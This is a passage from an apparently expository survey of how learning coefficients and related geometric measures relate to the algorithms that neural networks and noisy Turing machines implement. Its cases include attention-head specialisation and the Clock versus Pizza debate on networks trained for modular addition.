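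The block of zeros is informative only because we know which table entry each coordinate belongs to. A suitable rotation of the coordinates makes any Hessian diagonal, and so full of zeros, whatever the program does. The evidence for separate control paths therefore comes from the loss together with the coordinate labels, and λ does not contain it because λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

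Murfet and Troiani also work out the second-order geometry of a complete machine, detectA, which accepts any string of As and Bs that contains at least one A. It starts in the reject state, moves right past each B, and switches to accept at the first A, where it stays. They run it for two steps on the inputs A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, which are equally likely.

There are 30 possible misreads, one for each dimension of the space, and 24 of them can't cause a wrong answer on their own.

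| Symbol and state | Misread | Wrong answers from a single misread |
|---|---|---|
| Blank, reject | Switches to accept | B (1) |
| A, reject | Stays in reject | BA (1) |
| A, accept | Switches to reject | A (1), AB (1), AA (1) |
| B, reject | Switches to accept | B (1), BA (1), BB (2) |
| B, reject | Head stays put | BA (2) |
| B, reject | Head moves left | BA (1) |

The numbers in brackets are the values of the influence functions. Three of the misreads affect only BA, so their influence functions are multiples of each other. Only four of the six functions are therefore linearly independent, and H curves in four of the 30 directions.

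Four is only two below the maximum, because with six inputs each influence function is a list of six numbers. The number falls from six to four because every misread affects A, AB and AA equally, and these are the strings on which the machine decides at the first symbol and never moves on. In this sense, the reduction shows that the geometry records something about the procedure.

Besides the 24 harmless misreads, the Hessian has two flat directions that combine misreads. In one of them, the probability of missing an A falls twice as much as the probability that the head stays put after a B rises. Murfet and Troiani see this trade-off as a sign of the machine's structure. They also note that it leads outside the space of noisy codes, because every misread has probability zero at the program and none can go lower. The direction describes the formula for H near the program, but no actual noisy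 machine lies along it.

### Whether the posterior can tell two programs apart

Two programs that give the right answer on every input have equal loss, so with enough data the posterior favours the one with lower λ. Murfet and Troiani conclude that the posterior can distinguish between implementations of the same function, and describe it as concentrating on programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". They call this view structural Bayesianism.

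The view combines two claims. The first is that the geometry around a program reflects its structure. The overlap formula supports this for noisy Turing machines. The second is that the posterior depends on that structure, which also requires the difference in structure to affect λ or one of the smaller terms in the free energy. The control-flow example establishes only the first claim. Murfet and Troiani call λ a starting point, because they expect the smaller terms to matter when a learner infers programs.

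Murfet and Troiani compare two programs for the same task in one of their worked examples. Both machines detect an A, but after finding one, the first stays there and the second moves left. Clift and colleagues had found the second machine by sampling from a posterior over programs. Murfet and Troiani vary one entry in each machine, the one that switches the state to accept when the machine reads an A. In both machines, the influence function is 1 on BA and 0 on the other five inputs, so both have a second derivative of 1/3 and a λ of 1/2 when only this entry varies.

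This tie depends on the model of noise. In the paper's model, the universal machine compares the current symbol and state with each rule in turn, drawing a fresh sample for every comparison. It could instead read each rule once per step and store the result. The paper doesn't consider this alternative, but two steps are few enough to follow by hand.

Let p be the probability of missing the A. On the inputs A, AB and AA, the first machine stays on the A and reads it again in the second step, so it gives a wrong answer only if it misses twice, with probability p². The second machine moves left onto a blank after the first step, so a single miss gives a wrong answer, with probability p. On BA, each machine reaches the A only in its second step, so both fail with probability p. The function H is (p² + 3p⁴)/6 for the first machine and 4p²/6 for the second. Their second derivatives at p = 0 are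 1/3 and 4/3, although λ is 1/2 for both.

If the data contain only A, AB and AA, then H is p⁴ for the first machine and p² for the second, and the coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2. A learner that could vary only this entry would favour the first machine by a factor of about n^(1/4), the same as for the switched-off unit. This preference comes from a difference between the algorithms, since only one machine checks the symbol again. But it appears only under a particular noise model and choice of data.

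### How much of the geometry belongs to the program

In an appendix, Murfet and Troiani accept that the geometry depends on the universal machine and on how noise enters it. Their example is a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer instead of running that part. Nothing inside the skipped part would show up in the geometry. They expect some dependence because, in their view, a program's internal structure belongs to the process that executes the rules, not to the table of rules. Program length also depends on the universal machine, but only up to a constant. They know of no comparable theorem for the geometry.

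They also say that an arbitrary way of making programs continuous would generally have no deep relation to program structure. They chose theirs because it comes from a notion of derivative in linear logic, a formal system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. The correspondence therefore holds for a carefully constructed parameter space, and nobody designed the weight space of a neural network to have this property.

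In the appendix, Murfet and Troiani also consider whether everything in the geometry has a computational meaning. Formally it does, because every coefficient in the expansion of H depends on counts of error syndromes. But they find this answer too strong, and they point out that no one has defined the computational structure of a Turing machine. Without a definition, they can only support the claim by collecting examples.

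One entry in the table for detectA seems to reflect the universal machine more than the program. The influence function counts one wrong answer when detectA wrongly switches to accept after the B in BA, even though accept is the right answer for BA. Because the universal machine samples the state again for each comparison, it can read "accept" when it checks the rule for reject and "reject" when it checks the rule for accept. It then finds no matching rule and remains in reject. This error couldn't occur if the machine read the state once and stored it.

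Part of the argument carries over to neural networks. If a network fits its targets exactly and the loss is the mean squared error, then after small weight changes the error on x is approximately the sum of the changes, each multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. These derivatives replace the influence functions, and the entries of the Hessian are again twice the averages of their pairwise products.

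But a derivative, unlike a count of errors in a program, can be negative, so changes to a network's weights can cancel each other in a way that misreads in a noisy code cannot. A network also has no table of rules specifying in advance what each weight is for. Murfet and Troiani present the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis, and the multiplying network remains a counterexample to the coordinate-free version of that hypothesis.

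### Coefficients for parts of a network

A researcher who knows which weights belong together can measure parts of the network separately. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* introduced two kinds of restricted learning coefficient. In the weight-restricted kind, only the weights in a chosen part vary, and the rest keep their trained values. In the data-restricted kind, all the weights vary, but the loss is averaged over a chosen dataset. The two restrictions can be combined.

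In the multiplying network, the natural parts are the three units. Each has an output weight and two incoming weights. When a unit is active, rescaling its weights leaves its output unchanged, so only two of the three directions affect the loss. The loss is locally a sum of two squares, so the restricted coefficient is 1.

The third unit of solution A has all its weights at zero. If only this unit varies, the loss behaves like v²r⁴, where v is the output weight and r is the length of the incoming weight vector. The ratio for v is 1/2. In two dimensions, the area of a thin ring at distance r is proportional to r, so the ratio for r is (1 + 1)/4, which is also 1/2. The restricted coefficient is therefore 1/2. It is still 1/2 if only the output weight is zero or if only the incoming weights are zero.

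The restricted values are 1, 1 and 1/2 for solution A and 1, 1 and 1 for solution B, although the total is 3/2 for both. The restricted values don't add up to the total because the other units are held fixed and can't compensate for a change.

Pairs of units give more detail. The following table includes a network on the route from A to B whose third unit computes the same square as its first, (x1 + x2)².

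| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Units 1 and 2 | Units 1 and 3 | Units 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 5/4 | 5/4 | 3/2 |
| On the route | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 5/4 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| Solution B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

A pair has the value 3/2 if its two units compute different squares, because it can then adjust all three coefficients of the function. If the units compute the same square, or one is unused, the pair can adjust only two coefficients to first order. The third responds only at higher order and contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2.

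These values show which units are active and which duplicate each other, but not what the units compute. Rotating the incoming weights of B's second and third units by 20 degrees replaces x1² and x2² with the squares of two mixtures of the inputs. The function stays the same, and so does every value in B's row.

Restricting the data as well separates these two networks. On inputs with x2 = 0, the unit that computes x2² has a restricted coefficient of 1/4, because a small incoming weight from x1 affects the output only through its square. In the rotated network, every unit responds to x1, so all three restricted coefficients are 1/2. But to find this difference, a researcher would have to suspect that some unit ignores x1 and choose the data accordingly.

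### Attention heads in a small language model

In 2024, researchers introduced restricted coefficients and measured them in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Thejmodel was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. To measure one head, the researchers ran the usual noisy sampling procedure but changed only that head's weights. They repeated the measurement throughout training, which gave a curve for each head.

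They also classified the heads independently. Previous-token and current-token heads attend to a fixed position. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" appeared earlier and "Prior" appears again, they raise the probability of "Art". The remaining heads, which the researchers called multigram heads, mostly help predict common token sequences the model has memorised.

A standard clustering method sorted the curves into groups that matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher restricted coefficients, while heads with lower coefficients tended to follow procedures that are easy to state, such as induction or matching brackets.

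The two induction heads ended training with nearly identical weight-restricted coefficients, so that measure alone couldn't distinguish them. When the researchers instead computed the coefficients using the loss on code from GitHub, one head had a much higher value than the other. They predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head in turn and looked at the tokens where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value, these tokens included more punctuation and special characters.

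Data restriction also led them to a group of heads that nobody had described. They measured the coefficients on text that a smaller, one-layer model had generated and that contained only simple patterns. Late in training, the coefficients of the multigram heads in the first layer fell. The researchers suspected that these heads had stopped storing simple sequences and had begun to support heads in the second layer. Experiments that changed the signals between the layers supported this explanation, especially for nested brackets.

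The evidence has limits. The researchers say they could not have confidently clustered the heads from the values at the end of training, because the grouping depended on the shapes of the curves over time. They also trusted only the order of the estimates, not their values. The experiment shows that restricted coefficients reflect what a part of the model does, but different types of head compute different functions, so it doesn't compare two ways of computing the same function.

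### Susceptibilities

Choosing a new dataset for every suspected specialisation is slow. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead measure how each part of a network responds to many small changes in the data. For a part C, such as an attention head, they move only the weights in C and average the resulting rise in loss under the sampler's noise. This average is closely related to the restricted coefficient. The susceptibility of C is the rate at which the average changes as the data shift slightly towards another distribution, such as legal text.

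Measuring a susceptibility doesn't require new data mixtures for the sampler. Adding a small amount h of a new loss term changes the sampler's probabilities by a factor of e^(−nβh·ΔL), where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the ordinary data. Differentiating with respect to h and dividing by nβ gives

susceptibility of C = −(covariance of the rise in loss due to C with ΔL)

One set of samples for each part is therefore enough to compute its response to any number of shifts, including a shift towards a single token in its context. After Baker and colleagues subtract the average over tokens, a negative value means that changes to C that harm the model overall also make this token less likely. They take this as a sign that C helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that C makes the token harder to predict.

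They computed susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then looked for the main patterns with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the susceptibilities vary most.

The first pattern was almost the same for all heads. It accounted for 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, and it separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The second pattern separated the induction heads, together with the three first-layer heads that supply them with information, from all other heads. This grouping matched the circuit found in earlier experiments that disabled heads, and it appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points. But the second pattern accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in the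 first layer and 0.39% in the second. A third pattern had a weaker connection to bracket matching.

The method recovered a known circuit without using the earlier labels. The consistency across four models is good evidence that the second pattern is real, even though it is small. However, the researchers decided in advance to treat each head as a part, and they interpreted the patterns using six kinds of token that they had also chosen, one of which was the induction pattern. They say their main limitation is the quality of the sampling, because the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

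*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) tests whether any random disturbance of the weights would give similar results, or whether the shape of the loss matters. In a model with 32 parts, it replaces the sampler with plain Gaussian noise, which moves the weights without regard to the loss. The parts then respond far more alike, so the measurements distinguish them less well. This supports the claim that the loss geometry contributes information about the parts.

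Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities to change what a network learns. In the same small language model, they gave more weight to tokens with strong negative values in the second pattern, and the induction circuit formed earlier. Giving those tokens less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming.

Wang and Murfet also applied the method to the bracket task, in which one solution checks nesting and the other compares the counts of opening and closing brackets. For each training example, they measured how much the λ of each solution would change if that example were given more weight. The two changes differed most for strings that were almost correctly nested or had almost equal counts. When they retrained networks on reweighted data, the proportion that learned each solution shifted as they had predicted.

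This is the most direct evidence that differences in λ can influence which algorithm ordinary training finds. But the two bracket solutions compute different functions, so the experiment doesn't show that λ has this influence when two algorithms compute the same function.

### What the choice of parts assumes

Restricted coefficients and susceptibilities both depend on how the network is divided into parts. In the multiplying network, the division is obvious because each unit squares its own weighted sum. If someone instead chose parts that mixed weights from several units, the value of 1/2 for A's third unit would disappear, although the network and its loss would be the same.

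The steps of an algorithm in a language model need not correspond to individual attention heads, although treating each head as a part is convenient. The induction circuit in the model of Baker and colleagues uses five heads in two layers, and none carries out the whole procedure alone. Susceptibilities can reveal such a group when its heads respond to data in similar ways. If one head contributes to two procedures, its susceptibilities combine the effects of both.

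The choice of data also involves assumptions. The comparison on GitHub code separated the two induction heads because they handled code differently. If they had differed on some other kind of text, the same comparison might have shown no difference. Equal restricted values therefore mean only that the comparison found no difference for the chosen parts and data.

A researcher can tell solutions A and B apart by their restricted coefficients, because the unused unit in A has a lower value than any unit in B. This difference doesn't affect which solution a Bayesian learner prefers when it can vary all nine weights, because the free energy then depends on the total λ rather than the restricted coefficients.

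## Do networks trained on modular addition really learn different algorithms?

The two algorithms in the multiplying network have the same λ, but nobody trained that network. Testing whether λ misses differences that arise in practice requires trained networks that compute the same function in different ways, and modular addition is the standard example. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) argued that small transformers trained on this task each learn one of two algorithms. Later papers from another group argue that these networks all share a single algorithm. If that is right, a "Clock" network and a "Pizza" network with equal λ would differ much less than their names suggest.

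### Adding numbers on a circle

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs, and trained on 80% of them. The network starts with no information about how the numbers are related. It learns a vector, called an embedding, for each number. It then gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest one. Networks often fit the training pairs long before they get the remaining pairs right, a delay known as grokking.

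The Fourier approach places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is a whole number. Angles wrap around after a full turn, just as remainders wrap around after p. On a clock face, p = 12 and k = 1, so each number is 30 degrees from the next. The number 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. This matches the remainder when 8 + 6 = 14 is divided by 12.

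A network can score each answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this sum. The answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 both score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. Adding a second frequency widens the gap. With k = 5, neighbouring numbers are 150 degrees apart, so 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the scores from both frequencies are added, the answer 2 gets a total of 2 and no other answer gets more than 1. Trained networks also combine several frequencies, each with its own group of neurons, called a frequency circuit.

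### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms begin by placing a and b on the circle at (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb), where w = 2πk/p. They differ in how they combine the two points.

The Clock adds the angles, using the identities

cos w(a+b) = cos wa·cos wb − sin wa·sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa·cos wb + cos wa·sin wb

This requires multiplying coordinates of a by coordinates of b. A transformer's attention layer can supply such products, because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input. The resulting logit for the answer c is

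Clock: cos w(a+b−c)

The Pizza adds the two vectors instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

On the clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), at 210 degrees and 0.87 from the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add to 2, is at 30 degrees on the edge. Every pair whose answer is 2 has its midpoint on the line through these two points and the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the algorithm its name.

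The network then has to treat both ends of a line alike. Absolute values are enough for this, and ReLU units can compute them, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If (x, y) is the sum of the two vectors, |x| − |y| is roughly proportional to the cosine of the doubled angle, and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 is roughly proportional to its sine. For 8 and 6 these come to 0.63 and 1.22, which is a direction of 63 degrees. The nearest number is 2, at 60 degrees. The logit is approximately

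Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor makes the Pizza unreliable for some pairs. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the two pairs have different answers. When p is an odd prime, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that come close still produce weak logits. For those pairs, the network relies on circuits for other frequencies, where the two numbers are farther from opposite.

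### What Zhong and colleagues found

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already identified the Clock in a standard one-layer transformer. Zhong and colleagues compared such a network with one whose attention pattern was fixed, so that its attention could not multiply the inputs together. They also trained networks that blended the fixed and learned patterns. The attention rate α sets the blend, from 0 (fully fixed) to 1 (fully learned).

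They used two measures to classify the networks:

- **Distance irrelevance** compares the logits of the correct answers. It is the average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. It is low when the logit depends mainly on the difference, as in the Pizza. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85.
- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. If a network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two responses are identical and the score is 100%. In the Clock, the response to a change in a depends on b, so the two generally differ. The fixed-attention network scored 99.37% and the standard one 33.36%.

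They then removed everything from the networks' embeddings except one circle. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. In the standard network, accuracy did not depend on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate and the width of the network, and found a sharp boundary between the Pizza and Clock algorithms. Networks with low attention rates mostly implemented the Pizza, and those with high rates mostly implemented the Clock. In wider networks, the boundary was at a higher attention rate. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

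Many networks ran several procedures at once. The fixed-attention network used three main circles, and one circle alone gave only 32.8% accuracy. Each main circle also had a companion that placed nearly opposite points from the main circle close together, but these companions contributed little to the final answers. Other networks had embeddings that looked like lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. In one standard network, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded.

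### The case for a single algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us split a calculation modulo a composite number into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If an answer between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two sets share only one number in that range.

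A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide it by, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets. Consider a neuron with frequency 17. Since 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, increasing a number by 7 rotates its angle by two full turns plus about 6 degrees. The neuron therefore responds almost equally to 3, 10 and 17, which belong to one approximate coset. Each frequency circuit adds most to the scores of a different approximate coset, and the correct answer gets the highest total.

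McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For p = 59, their bound implies that with four random frequencies, each contributing at most 1 to a logit, the correct answer's logit exceeds every other by more than 0.4 with probability at least one half. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in both kinds of transformer and in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention.

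They also report that neurons in the first layer after the embeddings or attention are closely approximated by one cosine wave in a plus one in b. When they replaced the neurons of MLPs with these fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. For a composite modulus, 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. This tendency is the best evidence for the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because the Fourier approach alone doesn't predict it.

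But the shared algorithm is a template, and McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can carry it out in very different ways. They compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether the nodes are stored in a queue or a linked list. The template would also fit almost any network that adds up evidence from several frequencies. A cosine is positive over half the circle, so each frequency circuit gives graded support to many answers and doesn't strictly exclude the rest. Their result settles the question at the level of overall strategy, but not at the level where Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two algorithms.

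### Disc or torus

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks have the same internal representation, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it does not occur naturally in trained networks.

Their theorem concerns the neurons of one frequency circuit in the first layer, before the ReLU. It assumes that each neuron computes

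cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ)

where θa and θb are the angles of the two inputs and the phases φ and ψ are fixed for each neuron. It also assumes that φ and ψ have the same distribution across training runs and are not confined to a few special values.

If φ = ψ in every neuron, the formula becomes

(cos θa + cos θb)·cos φ − (sin θa + sin θb)·sin φ

Every neuron is then a mixture of the same two quantities, the coordinates of the vector sum, and the input pairs fill a disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases are independent, the neurons together contain the four separate quantities cos θa, sin θa, cos θb and sin θb. These describe one circle for each input, and the two circles together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, in four dimensions. Adding the matching coordinates of the two circles projects the torus onto the disc.

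The Clock's circle cannot arise under these assumptions, because it requires products of the inputs and the assumed formula contains none. The theorem therefore can't show that trained networks avoid the Clock. Evidence for that has to come from measuring how well their neurons fit the formula.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one frequency circuit in each of two networks, a Clock and a Pizza, that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance. In a network that received the two embeddings concatenated instead of added, four components each explained about 25%.

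These percentages indicate how closely the phases agree. Under the assumed formula, if a neuron's phases differ by g, a fraction sin²(g/2) of its variance lies outside the disc's two dimensions. A fraction below 1% therefore means the phases typically differ by less than about 11 degrees, or roughly two of the 59 steps around the circle. If the phases were independent, half the variance would lie outside, which gives the four equal quarters seen in the concatenated network.

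The number of components alone doesn't rule out the Clock, since a circle is also two-dimensional. The positions of the points are more informative. In both released networks, the points spread across a disc, and the neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle. Zhong and colleagues had treated this dependence on distance as characteristic of the Pizza.

To check whether the pattern was general, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more networks of four types: MLPs with added inputs, MLPs with concatenated inputs, and transformers with fixed or learned attention. Their main text reports 703 networks in total, while the appendix reports 703 of each type. For every neuron, they recorded the input pair (a, b) that activated it most, which has a = b when the phases match. On a statistical measure of the distance between distributions, the two transformer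 types were only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were 0.17 to 0.21 from the concatenated MLPs.

They also counted the holes in the representations of 100 networks for each type and depth. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two independent loops and an enclosed cavity. The first layer was usually a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the MLPs with added inputs, and a torus in the concatenated MLPs. Later layers tended towards a circle in all four types. The training settings differed from those of Zhong and colleagues, including the form and strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so these statistics may not apply to their networks.

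Some of the original difference remains. The two kinds of transformer were still 0.775 apart on gradient symmetricity, a gap that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues class as very strong, and 0.208 apart on distance irrelevance. Neither measure could classify every network correctly. Both kinds of transformer were also far from the MLPs with added inputs on these measures, although the same researchers describe all three as nearly the same based on their phases.

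Part of the explanation is that a few first-layer neurons in transformers with learned attention also contain a wave in a + b. Attention therefore does some multiplication, but too little to carry out the whole Clock algorithm. In a shorter account, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza neurons in the first layer and Clock interactions in later layers and in the logits.

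The two groups still disagree about how the standard network's outputs depend on a − b, which an interchange intervention could test. On a clock face, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 both give 2. In a pure Clock, the two pairs produce identical states after attention, so swapping those states would change nothing. In a pure Pizza, replacing the state for 1 and 1 with the state for 8 and 6 would reduce the logits by about 13%.

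### Which differences survive

Two networks that solve modular addition can differ at several levels:

| Level | Possible difference | Status after the re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | 17, 3 and 44 in one network, others in another | Survives |
| Number of frequencies | A handful, or all 29 for p = 59 | Survives and depends on the architecture |
| Size of the circuits | Few or nearly all of a layer's neurons | Survives and depends on the training method |
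| First-layer representation | Disc or torus | Survives between networks with added and concatenated inputs |
| Combining a and b | Multiplication by attention, or vector addition followed by ReLUs | Reduced to a difference of degree |
| Overall strategy | Clock and Pizza as unrelated procedures | Does not survive |

The choice of frequencies is the most superficial of these differences. If a + b = c modulo 59, then 2a + 2b = 2c modulo 59. Rearranging the embeddings and outputs to match this doubling turns a circuit with frequency 17 into one with frequency 34, and the loss over the full table of pairs stays the same. This only permutes the weights, so λ stays the same too.

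The number of frequencies is harder to explain. MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn all available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a few, and they do not know why.

Networks with the same strategy can also use very different numbers of neurons, and the difference matters in practice. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with p = 31 and varied the rule that updates the weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced a Fourier solution and not the Pizza. This is consistent with the torus that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks that, like these, received concatenated inputs. With ordinary training, the first layer used the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning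 signal of equal size, that number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The more concentrated networks later learned subtraction about twice as fast, and the more distributed ones coped better when the researchers deleted neurons.

The shape of the waves can also vary. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) constructs three idealised networks from different combinations of cosine and square waves, and proves that all three almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows without limit.

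The disc and the torus differ in a similar way to solutions A and B of the multiplying network. The pairs (8, 6) and (6, 8) are separate points on the torus but the same point on the disc, so the disc network's first layer doesn't record which number came first. A linear map can turn the torus into the disc, but no map can recover the order of the inputs from the disc. Whether the two networks use different algorithms again depends on the level of detail we choose.

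The disc and the torus also offer a cleaner test of λ than the Clock and the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues' typical Clock and Pizza networks had different attention rates, so any difference in λ between them could come from the architecture. A network with concatenated inputs can represent both the disc and the torus. It adds the embeddings if its weights for the two inputs are equal, and otherwise it can keep them separate. A researcher could therefore compare the two representations in networks with the same number of weights, provided that both are minima of the loss.

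### The parallel dispute over permutations

McCracken and colleagues describe a similar dispute about networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the Clock is a special case of a general method, in which a network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues then concluded that models trained under identical conditions used cosets, such as the set of all permutations that move the first item to the third place. Wu and colleagues later sought a unified account in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024).

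Here the interpretations differed even though the training conditions were the same, so at least part of the disagreement came from the methods of analysis. McCracken and colleagues have a stake in the outcome, because their suggestion that approximate cosets may explain networks trained on every kind of group relies on the coset interpretation. They tested only modular addition and acknowledge that the groups between these two extremes remain unexplored.

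### The set of possible solutions

Studies of individual networks show which solutions training happened to reach. In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead ask what all the solutions of a certain kind have in common. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. The addition table modulo p and the multiplication table of any finite group are both examples.

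Weight decay continues to shrink a network's weights after the network has fitted the training data. Gu and colleagues therefore study an idealised endpoint of training, the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights that still score the correct answer at least 1 higher than any other answer on every training example. Many solutions can have this same smallest sum. They call a task "all-good" for a given training set if every one of these solutions reaches a chosen accuracy on the unseen entries, "no-good" if none does, and "mixed" if only some do.

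They prove that modular addition becomes all-good as the table grows, as long as training covers a fixed fraction of the entries. For any chosen accuracy below 100%, the probability that every minimum-norm solution reaches it tends to one. The same holds for every family of finite abelian groups, in which the order of the inputs doesn't affect the result. But for a Latin square chosen at random, the probability that any learner reaches a fixed positive accuracy on the unseen entries tends to zero, because there are so many Latin squares that the observed entries give too little information about the rest.

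Gu and colleagues' proof for addition uses the Fourier approach. They construct a network with roughly log p frequencies that solves the whole table with small weights, so any minimum-norm solution has a norm no larger than this network's. They then show that, for almost all training sets, no network with such small weights fits the observed entries but is wrong on a fixed fraction of the table.

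Experiments with p = 97 disguised addition by shuffling the rows, columns and symbols of its table. One shuffled table had 9,118 terms when written as a polynomial, compared with two for x + y. All 30 networks trained on shuffled tables eventually generalised, with a median accuracy of 100% on unseen entries. The 24 networks trained on Latin squares built from random matchings fitted their training data, but their accuracy on unseen entries stayed below 0.14%. Shuffling changes only the order of a network's embeddings and outputs, so reordering the weights of any network that solves ordinary addition gives a network that solves the shuffled table.

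Networks trained on tables of 64 symbols sometimes learned only part of the answer. One table combined a simple two-way pattern with a random square of 32 symbols. Networks predicted the two-way part correctly more than 98% of the time, but their accuracy on full answers was no better than chance. Gu and colleagues caution that trained networks like these need not belong to the minimum-norm set.

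The theorem shows that minimum-norm solutions to addition nearly always give the same answers, but not that they compute those answers in the same way. The network Gu and colleagues study has separate embeddings for its two inputs, so it can represent either the disc or the torus. The proof does not determine which of the two has the smaller norm, or whether both are minimum-norm solutions.

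## What measured learning coefficients do and do not separate in modular arithmetic

Since 2023, researchers have estimated λ in several sets of networks that learn addition modulo p. The estimates distinguish networks that have learned the rule from those that have memorised a table. They hardly change with the number of frequency circuits, and many changes of frequency cannot affect λ because of a symmetry of the task. No published study appears to compare λ between Clock-like and Pizza-like networks, or between networks with a disc and those with a torus.

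### Learning a rule and memorising a table

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, reported early estimates from a hackathon project. Their networks had one hidden layer. Separate linear maps carried the embeddings of a and b to that layer, where the network added the results and applied GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Panickssery and Vaintrob trained networks for five primes up to 53 and estimated the learning coefficient with the sampling method of Lau and colleagues, averaging over five runs for each prime.

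For networks that generalised, the estimated learning coefficient grew almost linearly with p, at about 8p. Panickssery and Vaintrob then trained the same architecture on random tables that gave the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a) but followed no other rule, so the networks could only memorise them. The estimates for these networks grew roughly with the square of p. For p up to 25, they matched 0.8p², the number of entries in the training data, apart from a constant offset. At p = 25, 8p is 200 and 0.8p² is 500. The quadratic fit worsened for larger p, and Panickssery and Vaintrob believe that larger networks would restore it.

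In theory, they expected a network with a single frequency circuit to have a learning coefficient of 4p. They left the derivation to a later post, but we get 4p if a circuit needs two coordinates for each of the p numbers in the embedding and two for each of the p answers in the output layer. The measured coefficient grows about twice as fast with p. They suggest this is because the sampler was exploring weights that run at least two circuits at once.

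The gap between theory and measurement may be larger than a factor of two. Panickssery and Vaintrob define their coefficient as d in a volume law of the form δ^(d/2), so d is twice λ. If 4p is a value of d while 8p is an estimate of λ, the gap is a factor of four. In either case, both the theoretical and measured values grow linearly with p.

Based on this project, Vaintrob later claimed on a forum that λ captures the complexity of algorithms very precisely. The growth rates support this claim, since a rule for p numbers needs weights in proportion to p and a memorised table needs them in proportion to p². But the precision is in how λ grows with p, not in its values, and the comparison covers only two kinds of solution, which differ greatly in complexity.

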